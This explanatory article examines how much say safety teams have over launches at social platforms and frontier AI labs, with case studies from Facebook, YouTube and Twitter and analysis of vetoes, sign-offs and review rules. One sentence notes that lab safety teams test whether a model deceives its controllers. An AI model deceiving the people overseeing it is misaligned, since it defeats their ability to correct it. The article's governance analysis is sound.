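# Safety teams' authority over product launches at social platforms and AI labs

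## What launch authority means and how a launch is decided

Launch authority is the power to decide whether and when a launch goes ahead, or to block it. A launch, usually called a release in the case of an AI model, makes a new or changed product, feature or model available to users. In most technology companies, the people who build and sell the product hold this power. These companies also employ people to foresee harm, but their say over launches varies widely between companies.

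Social platforms and frontier AI labs have faced the problem most openly. Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube built large trust-and-safety teams to write and enforce rules on abuse and harmful content, but those teams could warn about a product far more often than they could stop it. Frontier AI labs build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, many of them have published conditions for releasing a model, and some have given a named officer or a board committee a part in the decision. It is hard to tell whether safety staff have more authority at the labs than at the platforms, because an organisation chart doesn't show whether a "head of safety" can halt a product or only raise concerns about it.

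### From proposal to launch

A launch usually starts with a team of engineers, designers and data scientists working with a product manager, who decides what to build and in what order. The team builds a new version and runs an A/B test, giving it to a small share of users and comparing them with users who still have the old one. The team then takes the results to a meeting. *The Launch Review*, a set of practitioner's notes on changes to search engines, describes a typical one. It lists the product manager, data scientists, engineers and the owner of the experiment as attendees, but nobody who works on safety. They review a document containing the success criteria the team set before the test, the A/B results, ratings by human judges and user feedback. They can ship the change to everyone, drop it or collect more data.

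The numbers used to decide a launch are mostly measures of success. For a social platform, they include how many people use a feature, how long they stay and how much revenue it brings. For an AI model, scores on benchmarks (standard tests of coding, mathematics and the like) serve much the same purpose. Mind the Product's *An approach to a data-driven product launch* describes the product manager's basic problem as growing revenue within an acceptable budget and acceptable quality. There are also good reasons to move fast. *Shipping is a Feature*, advice for product builders from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that a team's early ideas almost always change once it has customers, so the way to learn is to ship. On this view, delay means less learning as well as fewer sales. But a harm that is rare or slow, or that falls on people who never use the product, will hardly show up in a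 short A/B test.

Larger companies therefore add checks. A Learning Day's *product ramps launches and an 8 point checklist* (2021), from a product manager's blog, lists legal, security and safety checks as requirements before a major launch. It recommends bringing in lawyers as soon as there are designs and security staff as soon as there is a technical plan. At that stage reviewers can still get the design changed, whereas just before launch they can only ask for a delay.

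A reviewer's authority also depends on their role in the decision. Consultants at Bain & Company distinguish several roles. People with "input" supply facts and opinions but cannot veto the proposal. Those who must "agree", such as executives responsible for legal or regulatory compliance, have to sign off before it moves forward. One person "decides". At Intel, the head of a business group let a single planning manager decide which products to develop and left the product managers with input. Some product managers disliked this and kept second-guessing the planner until the head of the group reaffirmed the new roles.

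### Two kinds of safety team

Trust and safety developed to deal with what users do to one another. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *What We Do* applies the name to the teams that determine which content and behaviour are appropriate on an online service. The association's *Key Functions and Roles* lists jobs ranging from writing content rules and managing moderators to building detection software and investigating networks of abusers. Most of this work happens after launch. Some of these staff work on products before launch, but the association describes that part of the job in mild terms. Legal and product-policy staff "counsel" product teams, and content-policy staff give senior leaders recommendations.

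The history of these teams helps explain the mildness. Maxim, Parecki and Cornett, in *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, write from their experience at the video-calling company Zoom that such teams are most often "born in a crisis", after something bad has happened. By then the company already has a way of launching products, and the new team has to find a place in it. Money is the other difficulty. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who teaches the subject at Stanford, notes in his slides *How do Tech Companies Work* (2026) that many executives see trust and safety as a "cost center", a department counted as spending money but not earning it. The team disables ads, blocks accounts, slows development and lowers engagement, which worsens the numbers that a launch review depends on.

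Before users get access to a model, safety teams at frontier AI labs test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, whether it could carry out AI research on its own, and whether it deceives the people who are supposed to control it. Labs also employ trust-and-safety staff, whose work overlaps with that of the safety teams because, as Stamos points out, a generative AI tool produces harmful content, while a social network only distributes it.

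The labs differ from the social platforms mainly in having safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangers a lab tests for and what must be in place before it trains or releases a model. The first appeared in September 2023. In December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most of these frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a lab must add safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as filters on dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's rule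 is not to release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks.

This gives a lab's safety team a written condition to cite, which trust-and-safety staff rarely had. Somebody still has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are "sufficient". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules of this sort only move discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. The people who make those decisions hold much of the power over the release.

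### Five levels of authority

In a hypothetical case, a company has built a feature for its video app that matches strangers for live chat. In a trial, people who had the feature stayed in the app longer than those who didn't. The product team wants to launch on Monday. The safety team has found that adults can reach children by giving a false age, and it asks for two weeks to build and test a fix. The outcome depends on which of five levels of authority the safety team has.

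| Level | The rule | Who wins | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The person deciding on the launch is free to ignore the safety team's opinion, or not to ask for it. | The product team. The feature launches on Monday. | Perhaps an email. |
| Required review | The safety team must give its view before launch. The decision-maker may go against it. | The product team, provided the review is finished by Monday. | The review, plus a written reply if the rule demands one. |
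| Sign-off | The launch cannot proceed without the safety team's approval. | The safety team, unless the product team gets someone senior to press for approval. | An approval with a name and a date, or the lack of one. |
| Veto with override | The safety team's refusal stops the launch unless someone with a stated power overrules it. | The safety team, unless the chief executive (say) overrides it. | The refusal, and the override if the rule says that someone must write it down. |
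| Veto without override | Nobody in the company may launch over the refusal. | The safety team. The feature waits two weeks. | The refusal and its grounds. |

Replacing advice with required review creates a dated record of the safety team's finding. The requirement does not itself protect children who use the feature on Monday, but if an adult later harms a child through it, the company cannot claim that it did not know. That prospect will persuade some managers to delay the launch.

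People often use "sign-off" and "veto" interchangeably, but the two rules have opposite effects when the safety team doesn't respond. If the team is too short-staffed to review a feature, a sign-off rule blocks the launch and a veto rule allows it. A sign-off rule may also leave open what happens when the reviewers refuse. The dispute then goes to the executive over both the safety and product teams, who can in effect override the refusal without having to record it. A veto with a stated override makes this power explicit, but how much it protects anyone depends on who holds the override. If it belongs to the executive who set the launch date, the veto guarantees the safety team only a discussion.

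US administrative law offers a close parallel, since Congress often gives one government agency a say in another's decisions. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, arrange these rules from weakest to strongest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies when it registers a pesticide, but need not. Other rules require an agency to consult, or to publish the other agency's comments with its own reply. The regulator that licenses hydropower dams may reject other agencies' recommendations only if it believes they conflict with its legal duties, and it must publish findings to support that belief. Among the strongest is the rule that the Secretary of the Interior cannot issue regulations on coal-mining waste until the EPA agrees. The hydropower rule has no exact match among the five levels, and a company could well copy it as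 a stronger form of required review. The two-week delay would then stand unless the product lead could show, in writing, that a stated exception applied.

Freeman and Rossi also warn against reading too much into a rule's formal rank. The Endangered Species Act only requires federal agencies to consult the wildlife agencies, but in practice this duty can work as a veto, because an agency that disregards the answer risks penalties and defeat in court. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A chief executive who always follows the safety team's advice has given the team real authority without changing any rules. A safety team that has a veto but has never dared to use it has only formal authority.

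Even a veto that the company cannot override has limits, because the company may still be able to replace whoever holds it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how labs govern the models they use internally, argues that the value of outside oversight boards depends on who can disband or overrule them, and cites OpenAI's former board as an example. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, doubt that an internal board's decisions can be legally binding. A contract can bind a company to an external board's decisions, but the worst legal consequence of breaking it is liability for breach of contract, so a company with enough at stake might break it and pay the damages.

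### Seven questions for judging an arrangement

Knowing the level is a start. To judge whether a safety team could really stop a launch, one has to know seven more things.

1. Which launches does the rule cover? If the video app's veto applies to "new products", the product lead can call live chat an update. There is an earlier gap as well. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that choices about which tests to run or which incidents to class as minor may have settled the matter long before.

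2. On what conditions can the safety team stop a launch? A condition can be a test result, a missing safeguard or simply the reviewer's judgement. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a fairly definite one: if it cannot reach the required level of protection, it must restrict the model's deployment.

3. Who decides? Rosenbacke and colleagues want the name of a person, and do not accept a committee or a job title. (Three of the four work on tools for recording decisions in this way, so they have an interest in the answer.) Committees without named owners do exist. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of ratings, G42 scored 90% for having a management-level risk committee and 0% for naming an owner for each risk.

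4. Who can overrule the decision, and must they record it? Schuett and colleagues suggest, as one option, that a board of directors could override an ethics board only with the same voting majority that the ethics board itself had reached. Rosenbacke and colleagues would put the overriding person's name in the record. Outside rules already push a little in this direction: according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some regulatory frameworks, the European Commission's among them, require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment.

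5. What staff, computing power and time do the reviewers get? Testing a model means running it a great many times, on chips that the research and product teams also want. Information belongs here too, because, as Schuett and colleagues observe, a company can withhold it, send it late or bury it in long documents. US prosecutors look at resources when they assess compliance departments, the staff who see that a company obeys the law. They expect those departments to have roughly what other key functions have, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Updates Its Corporate Compliance Programs Guidance*. For AI labs, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two figures for each new generation of model: how long the lab took to build it, and how long an independent team took to review it. A separate independent body, and not the lab, would define beforehand what counts as a completed review.

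6. Has anyone used the power, at a cost? A delay that nobody minded proves little. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) has prosecutors weigh how adequate and effective a company's programme was, and an early version of the guidance, in IADC's *Evaluation of Corp. Compliance Programs*, is blunter: it has them ask whether the company ever stopped or changed a specific deal because compliance staff objected. A simple count of stops can mislead, though. A team that gets designs changed early will have few launches left to block, and for that reason Rosenbacke and colleagues put more weight on how many decisions changed after a challenge.

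7. Who outside the company can enforce the arrangement? At most labs, Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They contrast this with bank supervisors, who can freeze a product or block a dividend. Powers of that kind do not use themselves, either. The Swiss supervisor had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had acted on some of them, but it had never used its strongest power when the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

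## Safety teams that could only advise: Facebook, YouTube and Twitter

Most of what outsiders know about launch decisions at social platforms comes from people who lost internal arguments. Former employees have leaked memos and testified to legislators. In 2026 some also gave evidence in trials over harm to young users, where the plaintiffs' lawyers chose many of the internal documents that jurors saw. The record therefore leans towards the safety staff's defeats. Launches they quietly stopped harmed nobody, so people had little reason to leak documents about them. For several decisions, though, the record does show who proposed what, who refused and on what grounds.

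### Growth targets and the route of a dispute

A cost centre can have a large budget. Facebook said in September 2021 that it had spent $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. It expected to spend more than $5 billion that year, about 4% of its revenue. But much of this work consisted of finding and removing bad posts and accounts, and a large budget for that doesn't give anyone a say over new features. Being a cost centre is a disadvantage because a company can't record a prevented fraud or assault as income, while any loss of engagement shows up in the next A/B test.

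Product staff had personal reasons to care about those numbers. Arturo Béjar, who was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and later returned as a contractor to work on safety, testified in August 2026 for the states suing Meta, Facebook's parent company. He said that reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used the products and for how long. He told jurors that safety was "an afterthought" in that setting, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disputes part of this account. In a deposition quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that the company had focused on metrics other than time spent for most of the past ten years. At another trial, lawyers showed him a 2022 document projecting that average daily time on Instagram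 would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. He replied that these were "milestones", not goals, according to KVIA.

Safety proposals that threatened growth or were likely to anger politicians went up to senior executives. At Facebook these included executives from the public-policy department, which dealt with governments and also had a say in content rules. In May 2020 the Wall Street Journal described one such dispute. Integrity staff had proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would reduce the spread of posts favoured by hyperactive users, who were more partisan than average. Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, objected that it could be unfair to harmless enthusiasts, such as Girl Scouts promoting their cookies. Zuckerberg heard both sides, approved the change at a fifth of its proposed strength, and asked the staff not to bring him something like that again.

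### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's main feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. He expected the change to reduce time spent on Facebook. But the Wall Street Journal, which obtained internal documents in 2021, found that the company was also worried about a decline in commenting and sharing.

The feed's software predicted how users would respond to each post and gave each kind of response a weight. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare for five, and a substantial comment for 30, even if it was angry. The software adjusted these points for how close the people were to each other. Facebook's data scientists warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new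 ranking had pushed them towards more negative campaigning.

Integrity staff then proposed fixes, including removing a boost for posts that the software predicted long chains of users would reshare. Facebook removed it for posts on health and civic subjects. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led an integrity team, proposed a wider change to Zuckerberg. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the interactions metric. Sixteen months later Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts.

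Another fix, which the New York Times reported in November 2020, began with a survey asking users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The team trained software to recognise the bad ones and move them lower in the feed. The first version worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the team weakened it, and the company approved that version.

A third effort succeeded outright when Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in September 2020. According to documents reported by the Washington Post, users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. Safety staff could evidently change the ranking when doing so did not reduce engagement, but a benefit to safety was seldom enough to justify a measurable loss of engagement.

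Facebook argued that any ranking system will promote some objectionable content, which is why it employed integrity teams, and that political division in America had been growing since long before social media. Both points are fair, but neither justifies letting the interactions metric determine whether a fix could launch.

### Cosmetic-surgery filters on Instagram

In autumn 2019 Facebook temporarily banned camera filters that imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery. That November Margaret Gould Stewart, its vice-president for product design, proposed making the ban permanent, citing mental-health experts' concerns. According to a lawsuit summarised by Silicon Republic, her colleagues unanimously supported the idea until one executive reported that Zuckerberg doubted whether the filters "represent real harm".

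The staff arranged a meeting with Zuckerberg for 2 April 2020. A document prepared for senior leaders cited academic research linking Facebook and Instagram to body-image problems, particularly among women and teenage girls, according to the complaint quoted by Fortune (2023). The meeting never took place. On 1 April Zuckerberg overrode the proposal by email and told staff to lift the temporary ban. Stewart replied that she would support his decision but said "for the record" that she thought it was wrong, given the risks.

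Zuckerberg has since defended the decision in a deposition that Fortune quoted. He said he cared about not restricting how people express themselves and had found the examples of harm anecdotal and unconvincing. Instagram allowed the filters but did not recommend them, and Meta says it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

Zuckerberg's argument about expression is serious, and growth may not have been his motive. The outcome depended largely on which side had the burden of proof. Zuckerberg wanted Stewart's side to show clear evidence that the filters caused harm, but such evidence about a new feature usually comes from studying people who already use it. A company that sets this standard will therefore launch first in most disputes. If the filters had instead stayed banned until someone showed they were safe, the same evidence would have kept the ban in place.

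### Recommendations on YouTube

YouTube set a goal in 2012 of a billion hours of viewing a day, and reached it in 2016. Its product chief said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing. Bloomberg's Mark Bergen spoke to more than 20 current and former staff for an investigation published in April 2019, and many described warnings about what the software was recommending.

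Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, YouTube's parent, made the most specific proposal. Before leaving in 2016, he suggested a middle category for videos that came close to breaking the rules, which YouTube would leave up but stop recommending. YouTube's head of policy turned it down. In February 2018, a video claiming that survivors of the Parkland school shooting were actors reached YouTube's list of trending videos. Policy staff suggested restricting the list to vetted news sources, and management refused. Bergen's source did not know why, but said that YouTube was then trying to increase the time people spent watching news.

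In January 2019 YouTube adopted something very like Zunger's idea, promising to recommend fewer "borderline" videos. By December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube told Bloomberg that tackling its hardest content problems had been its main focus for two years. In 2017 it had promised to increase the number of people at Google working on problem content to more than 10,000.

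The evidence on YouTube is thinner than for Facebook because it comes mostly from interviews. It is also uncertain how much harm the delay did. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found in a 2023 study that YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to people who did not already follow similar ones, but they collected their data in 2020, after the change. Still, YouTube had a workable remedy for about three years before launching it, and judging by its own figures, the remedy seems to have had a large effect.

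### Paid verification at Twitter

Twitter used to give a free blue badge to well-known accounts whose identity it had checked. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and decided to sell the badge to any subscriber. Platformer's *Elon only trusts Elon* describes a seven-page memo on the risks that the trust-and-safety team circulated on 1 November. The team put the impersonation of world leaders, advertisers and election officials in the highest risk category. It also pointed out that staff relied on the old badge to enforce the rule against impersonation, and that Twitter had no automatic way to remove badges from accounts.

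The team presented the memo to Esther Crawford, the director of product management in charge of the launch. Musk and his lawyer were also briefed. Crawford seemed sympathetic, but she rejected any suggestion that would delay the launch. The team did get one safeguard, a separate "official" label for some prominent accounts. Musk scrapped the label hours after it appeared and restored it two days later.

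Twitter launched the subscription on 9 November at $8 a month. Impostors posing as Eli Lilly, Tesla, Lockheed Martin and others bought badges. The fake Eli Lilly account announced that insulin was now free, and Twitter took six hours to remove the post. Eli Lilly paused its advertising. A Washington Post columnist obtained a badge for an account impersonating Senator Ed Markey, and Markey (2022) wrote to Musk to complain about the removal of safeguards. Musk halted new subscriptions on the evening of 10 November. Twitter relaunched the subscription on 12 December, this time reviewing each account before awarding the badge.

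Of the four cases, this one leaves the least doubt about what the safety staff knew. They identified the main danger eight days before the launch, and both the person running the product and the company's owner heard the warning. The company took about a month to add a basic check. Because the launch didn't need the safety team's approval, the company could give more weight to a date Musk had chosen himself than to the team's memo.

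### Disclosures and outcomes of the 2026 trials

Several cases over harm to young users reached court in 2026. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. Social media companies also agreed to pay $27 million to settle a Kentucky school district's claim, the same article reports. Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

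The largest case, brought by state attorneys general, opened in Oakland on 18 August and ended in a settlement eight days later. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) values the settlement at up to $17.1 billion. Of that, $12 billion is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar duties. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

The documents behind these cases are more relevant to launch decisions than the sums. In 2019 Meta considered making teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers could not easily contact them. It decided against the change after finding that it would "likely smash engagement", according to a court filing cited by Senator Schatz's office. By 2020 the growth team had estimated that the change would lose Meta 1.5 million teenage users, according to the plaintiffs' brief as described by the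 campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2025). The brief also alleges that the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended the change. KOAA reports that a Meta spokesperson told Scripps News the filing's allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes". According to Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), the company announced private accounts by default for new American users under 16 in 2021, and launched Teen Accounts, with wider protections, in 2024. Meta therefore adopted the main proposal in part two years after rejecting it, and more fully after five.

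A dispute over encryption complicates the safety staff's case. In March 2019, as Zuckerberg was preparing to encrypt Facebook's private messages, the head of content policy, Monika Bickert, wrote in an internal chat that the plan was "so irresponsible". She and others feared that the company could no longer report child exploitation to the police, according to Reuters' *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'* (2026). Meta went ahead and made encryption the default in 2023. Yet encryption also protects users, including children, from criminals and hostile governments. Schneier (2026), in *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption*, relays a warning that treating it as a harmful design choice is bad for everyone's security. If Bickert had held a veto that nobody could override, she could have blocked encryption because of the risk to children, and nobody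 in the company could have weighed that risk against the protection encryption gives users.

The settlement mostly covers features, not who decides on them. It bars certain "cosmetic procedure" filters, six years after Zuckerberg restored them, and limits teenagers' use at night. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and data and can report concerns to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but Bansal and Hendrix note that the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. None of the terms they describe gives Meta's safety staff a veto over new features.

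### Changes that safety staff did obtain

Facebook's conduct around the 2020 US election is the best evidence that its safety teams had some influence. They had prepared emergency "break glass" measures, including limits on recommending political groups and stricter demotion of posts that probably broke the rules. After the vote, Zuckerberg also agreed to give more weight to publishers that Facebook rated as trustworthy. These steps changed the product for enormous numbers of people, and the company accepted some loss of engagement to take them.

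Most of these measures were temporary. Frances Haugen, a former product manager who leaked thousands of internal documents, said in 2021 that Facebook switched safety measures off after the election to restore growth. It brought several back during the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook replied that it had adjusted the measures according to signals on the platform and had kept some, such as no longer recommending political groups. In both accounts, executives decided when to introduce the measures and when to lift them.

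Facebook also paused a whole product in September 2021, when Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, suspended work on a version for children under 13. He still supported the idea because children were already online and a supervised app might serve them better. By then 44 attorneys general had asked the company to drop the plan, and the Wall Street Journal had just published internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. That research had not stopped the project while it was only available inside the company, so the pause is stronger evidence of the influence of publicity than of the researchers' authority.

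### Power over accounts and power over products

Platform safety teams had a veto over content and accounts, although critics often say they had none. Facebook disabled 1.3 billion fake accounts in the last three months of 2020 without a product manager approving each one. On 8 January 2021 Twitter permanently suspended Donald Trump, then the US president. Vijaya Gadde, who ran its legal and policy work, led the decision while the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, was away in French Polynesia. This power had exceptions. Facebook's "cross-check" programme gave at least 5.8 million prominent users special treatment in 2020 and exempted some of them from the normal rules altogether.

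Power over products differed from power over individual accounts because a single product change affects every user and every growth target at once. A product change can also weaken moderation. Twitter's staff could suspend impostors before and after the paid badge launched in November 2022, but the badge removed the signal they had used to spot them and made impersonation cheaper and more convincing.

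No rule in the four cases gave safety staff a veto over a launch, but in practice they sometimes had more power than advisers. The temporary ban on surgery filters lasted for months, until the chief executive himself ended it, roughly as if safety staff had a veto that he could override. But Stewart and her colleagues had no right to the meeting he cancelled, and he did not have to explain his decision to them. Some later rules are firmer. Meta's privacy reviews operate under an order from a US regulator, and European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of some features before launch.

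### Break-up and cuts

Staff whose influence depends on executives' goodwill can also lose their team. Facebook's civic integrity team had worked on elections and political manipulation and had helped prepare the emergency measures. In December 2020, a month after the election, the company broke up the team and spread its members across other groups. Guy Rosen, the vice-president responsible for integrity, said this would bring their expertise to more of the company. Haugen said she stopped trusting Facebook to invest in keeping the platform safe when it broke up the team.

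In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people whose job was to look for harms in products under development. Meta said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. A court filing reported by Carrier Management (2023) alleges that Meta also defunded its mental-health team. Meta denies this and says it increased funding for well-being. The New York Times reported that layoffs at YouTube in January 2023 left one person in charge of misinformation policy worldwide.

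Twitter cut its staff the fastest. Musk dismissed about half the staff days before the verification launch, and the following weekend the company dropped about 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors. According to Platformer, one contractor lost access while making "critical changes to our child safety workflows". The company later told Australia's online-safety regulator that it had 279 trust and safety engineers in October 2022 and 55 by May 2023.

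## Choosing between advice, shared sign-off and a veto

Any way of deciding on launches will let some harmful ones through and hold back some good ones. How much authority a company gives its safety team largely determines which mistake it makes more often. A veto would have let Twitter's safety staff stop the paid badge in November 2022, but it would also have let Monika Bickert stop Facebook from encrypting private messages.

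### Who pays for a delay

The main argument for a veto is that the people who decide on a launch pay for any delay, while other people suffer most of the harm. In a hypothetical case, a product will earn its company $10 million a week but has a probability p of doing $500 million of harm. Two more weeks of testing and repairs would cost $20 million in revenue and halve that probability, preventing an average of $250 million × p in harm. Counting harm to everyone, the delay is worthwhile if p is above 8%.

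That calculation counts everyone's losses. Suppose the company bears only a tenth of the harm, through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Delay then saves the company only $25p million on average, so p must exceed 80% for the company to gain from waiting. If p is 30%, waiting would prevent $75 million of harm on average at a cost of $20 million, but the company would save only $7.5 million, so a product manager who correctly weighs the company's own costs will launch on time.

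In practice, a delay may only postpone revenue, which lowers the threshold for delaying a launch, but it also deprives users of something they might value, which raises it. Nobody can measure p for a new product very precisely, so most disputes are about what to assume when the evidence is thin, as with Instagram's surgery filters.

A veto lets someone who loses nothing from a delay judge whether a launch should go ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to a rocket countdown, in which each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch, so nobody has to win an argument first. Twitter's staff had to win an argument against a launch date that the company's new owner had chosen. Governments could also narrow the gap between 8% and 80% by making companies pay for more of the harm, or take some launch decisions themselves.

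### Reviewers who refuse too often

A reviewer can be biased in the opposite direction. Suppose the company blames its reviewer for every bad launch but rarely for a needless delay, so the reviewer counts all of the harm but only a hundredth of the cost of waiting. The reviewer will then favor delay whenever 250p exceeds 0.2, which means any p above 0.08%. If p is 1%, the reviewer will insist on a two-week delay that costs $20 million and prevents an expected $2.5 million of harm. A reviewer who counts none of the cost will delay at any p above zero, and may then ask for two more weeks.

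Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that reviewers may refuse launches to avoid blame, and compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sick. They want any inquiry after an accident to judge the decision rather than the outcome, by checking whether the people involved disclosed the evidence, admitted what they didn't know and answered warnings in writing. That would protect a reviewer who approved a launch for good reasons and was unlucky. It would do less to prevent needless refusals, because they cause no accident to investigate. A company that grants a veto should therefore also review a sample of past refusals, and an override would let it correct the worst ones at the time.

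A veto may also change who becomes head of safety. A chief executive who is bound by the safety head's refusals has a reason to appoint someone who seldom refuses. Users might be better off with an independent-minded adviser who spots a problem and has to persuade people than with a veto-holder who misses it. This objection is much weaker if the board, rather than the chief executive, appoints the safety head.

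### Leaving the decision with the product owner

People who think safety teams should only advise usually argue that the team shipping a product knows it best and should answer for what it does. If a separate department has to approve the product, the product team can start treating safety as that department's job, do the minimum needed to pass, and learn of serious problems only when it asks for approval.

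Software engineers have studied a version of this question. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, reported in 2019 that approval by an outside board or a senior manager slowed delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was linked to fewer failed changes. Slow approval led teams to release changes in larger batches, which are riskier. DORA recommends peer review during development and automated tests to catch faults early.

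Britain's financial regulator had similar doubts about the boards that some financial firms use to approve changes to their computer systems. The boards had approved over 90% of the major changes that the regulator examined for 2019, and some boards had rejected none, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021). Yet major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. The high approval rate could mean that teams fixed problems before submitting changes to the board, but given the incident rate, it seems at least as likely that the boards approved changes without properly checking them.

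This evidence is a strong argument against using a distant committee to catch coding errors, but a weaker one against a safety veto, because a failed software change usually causes trouble for the team that made it, often within hours. Facebook's product teams had no such warning when the new ranking pushed European parties towards negative campaigning. DORA still favours having senior people sign off on some decisions, including trade-offs between launching sooner and business risk, and many safety disputes involve trade-offs of that kind.

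Advice also depends on someone owning the risk. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) draws on 25 interviews and a survey of more than 300 people in product-management roles who work with generative AI. They held back from acting because they were unsure what responsible use required and felt that responsibility was spread among many people. Commitment from leaders and stated company principles were associated with more action, with some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely, though a survey cannot prove that leaders caused the difference. Still, a company that relies on product owners has to tell them plainly that they are responsible for the risk.

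### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Many technology companies employ "responsible AI" or "AI ethics" staff to work on problems such as unfairness, privacy and harmful output. Most of these staff are advisers, and researchers have asked them how well advising works.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mainly current and former ethics workers, some of them from trust-and-safety or civic-integrity teams. Product teams were friendly and said they wanted to help, but the ethics workers lacked authority and resources, and their proposals tended to fail if they might delay a launch. They relied on personal influence, which they lost in frequent reorganisations, and those who spoke up risked their careers. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements and similar worries.

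Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States for *Minimum Viable Ethics* and similarly found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring a problem than over getting it fixed. One scientist, brought in three months before a major launch at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, recalled being told: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The same scientist also described an ethics team that wanted to restrict sensitive uses of a generative AI product. The product team accepted its cautious recommendations for other parts of the system but kept the disputed function, which it saw as a selling point.

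Some staff thought this was the right division of labour. The scientist, though frustrated by compromises made for speed, said product managers should make the final decision because they also had to consider cost and benefits to users. Other interviewees said the legal department could stop things. One said that if a single lawyer declared something a legal requirement, that would override any amount of disagreement from executives. So these companies already have something like an internal veto, at least where the law is clear. Ethics staff learned to present their concerns as legal risks, and concerns that couldn't be presented that way were rarely a priority unless addressing them would improve the product.

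*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, but that support from employers remained uneven. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The research is good evidence that advisers often lack power over products, but it can't show whether companies that grant a veto launch fewer harmful products. It also mostly records the views of people who would gain from a veto.

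### Three lines of defence

Banks commonly use a "three lines of defence" model. The first line is the business itself, which provides the product and remains responsible for managing its risks. The second is a risk function that supplies expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management, examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. For the video app in the earlier example, the product team would be responsible for the risk that adults reach children through live chat. The safety team would test the age checks and contest weak ones. Auditors would find out whether the safety team had seen all the trial results, and tell the board if it had not.

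Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposes that AI companies adopt the model. Research leads and product managers would form the first line, under an executive such as the chief technology officer. A chief risk officer would lead the second, with help from legal and compliance staff. Internal auditors would form the third. Big technology companies already had auditors, who would need to learn about AI, while labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind would have to create an audit team or give someone the job.

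The second line does not automatically have a veto. Schuett places legal staff in the second line if they only support the business with opinions, and in the first line if they are responsible for compliance. A company could give the risk function a veto, but without one the three lines provide only a required review backed by an auditor.

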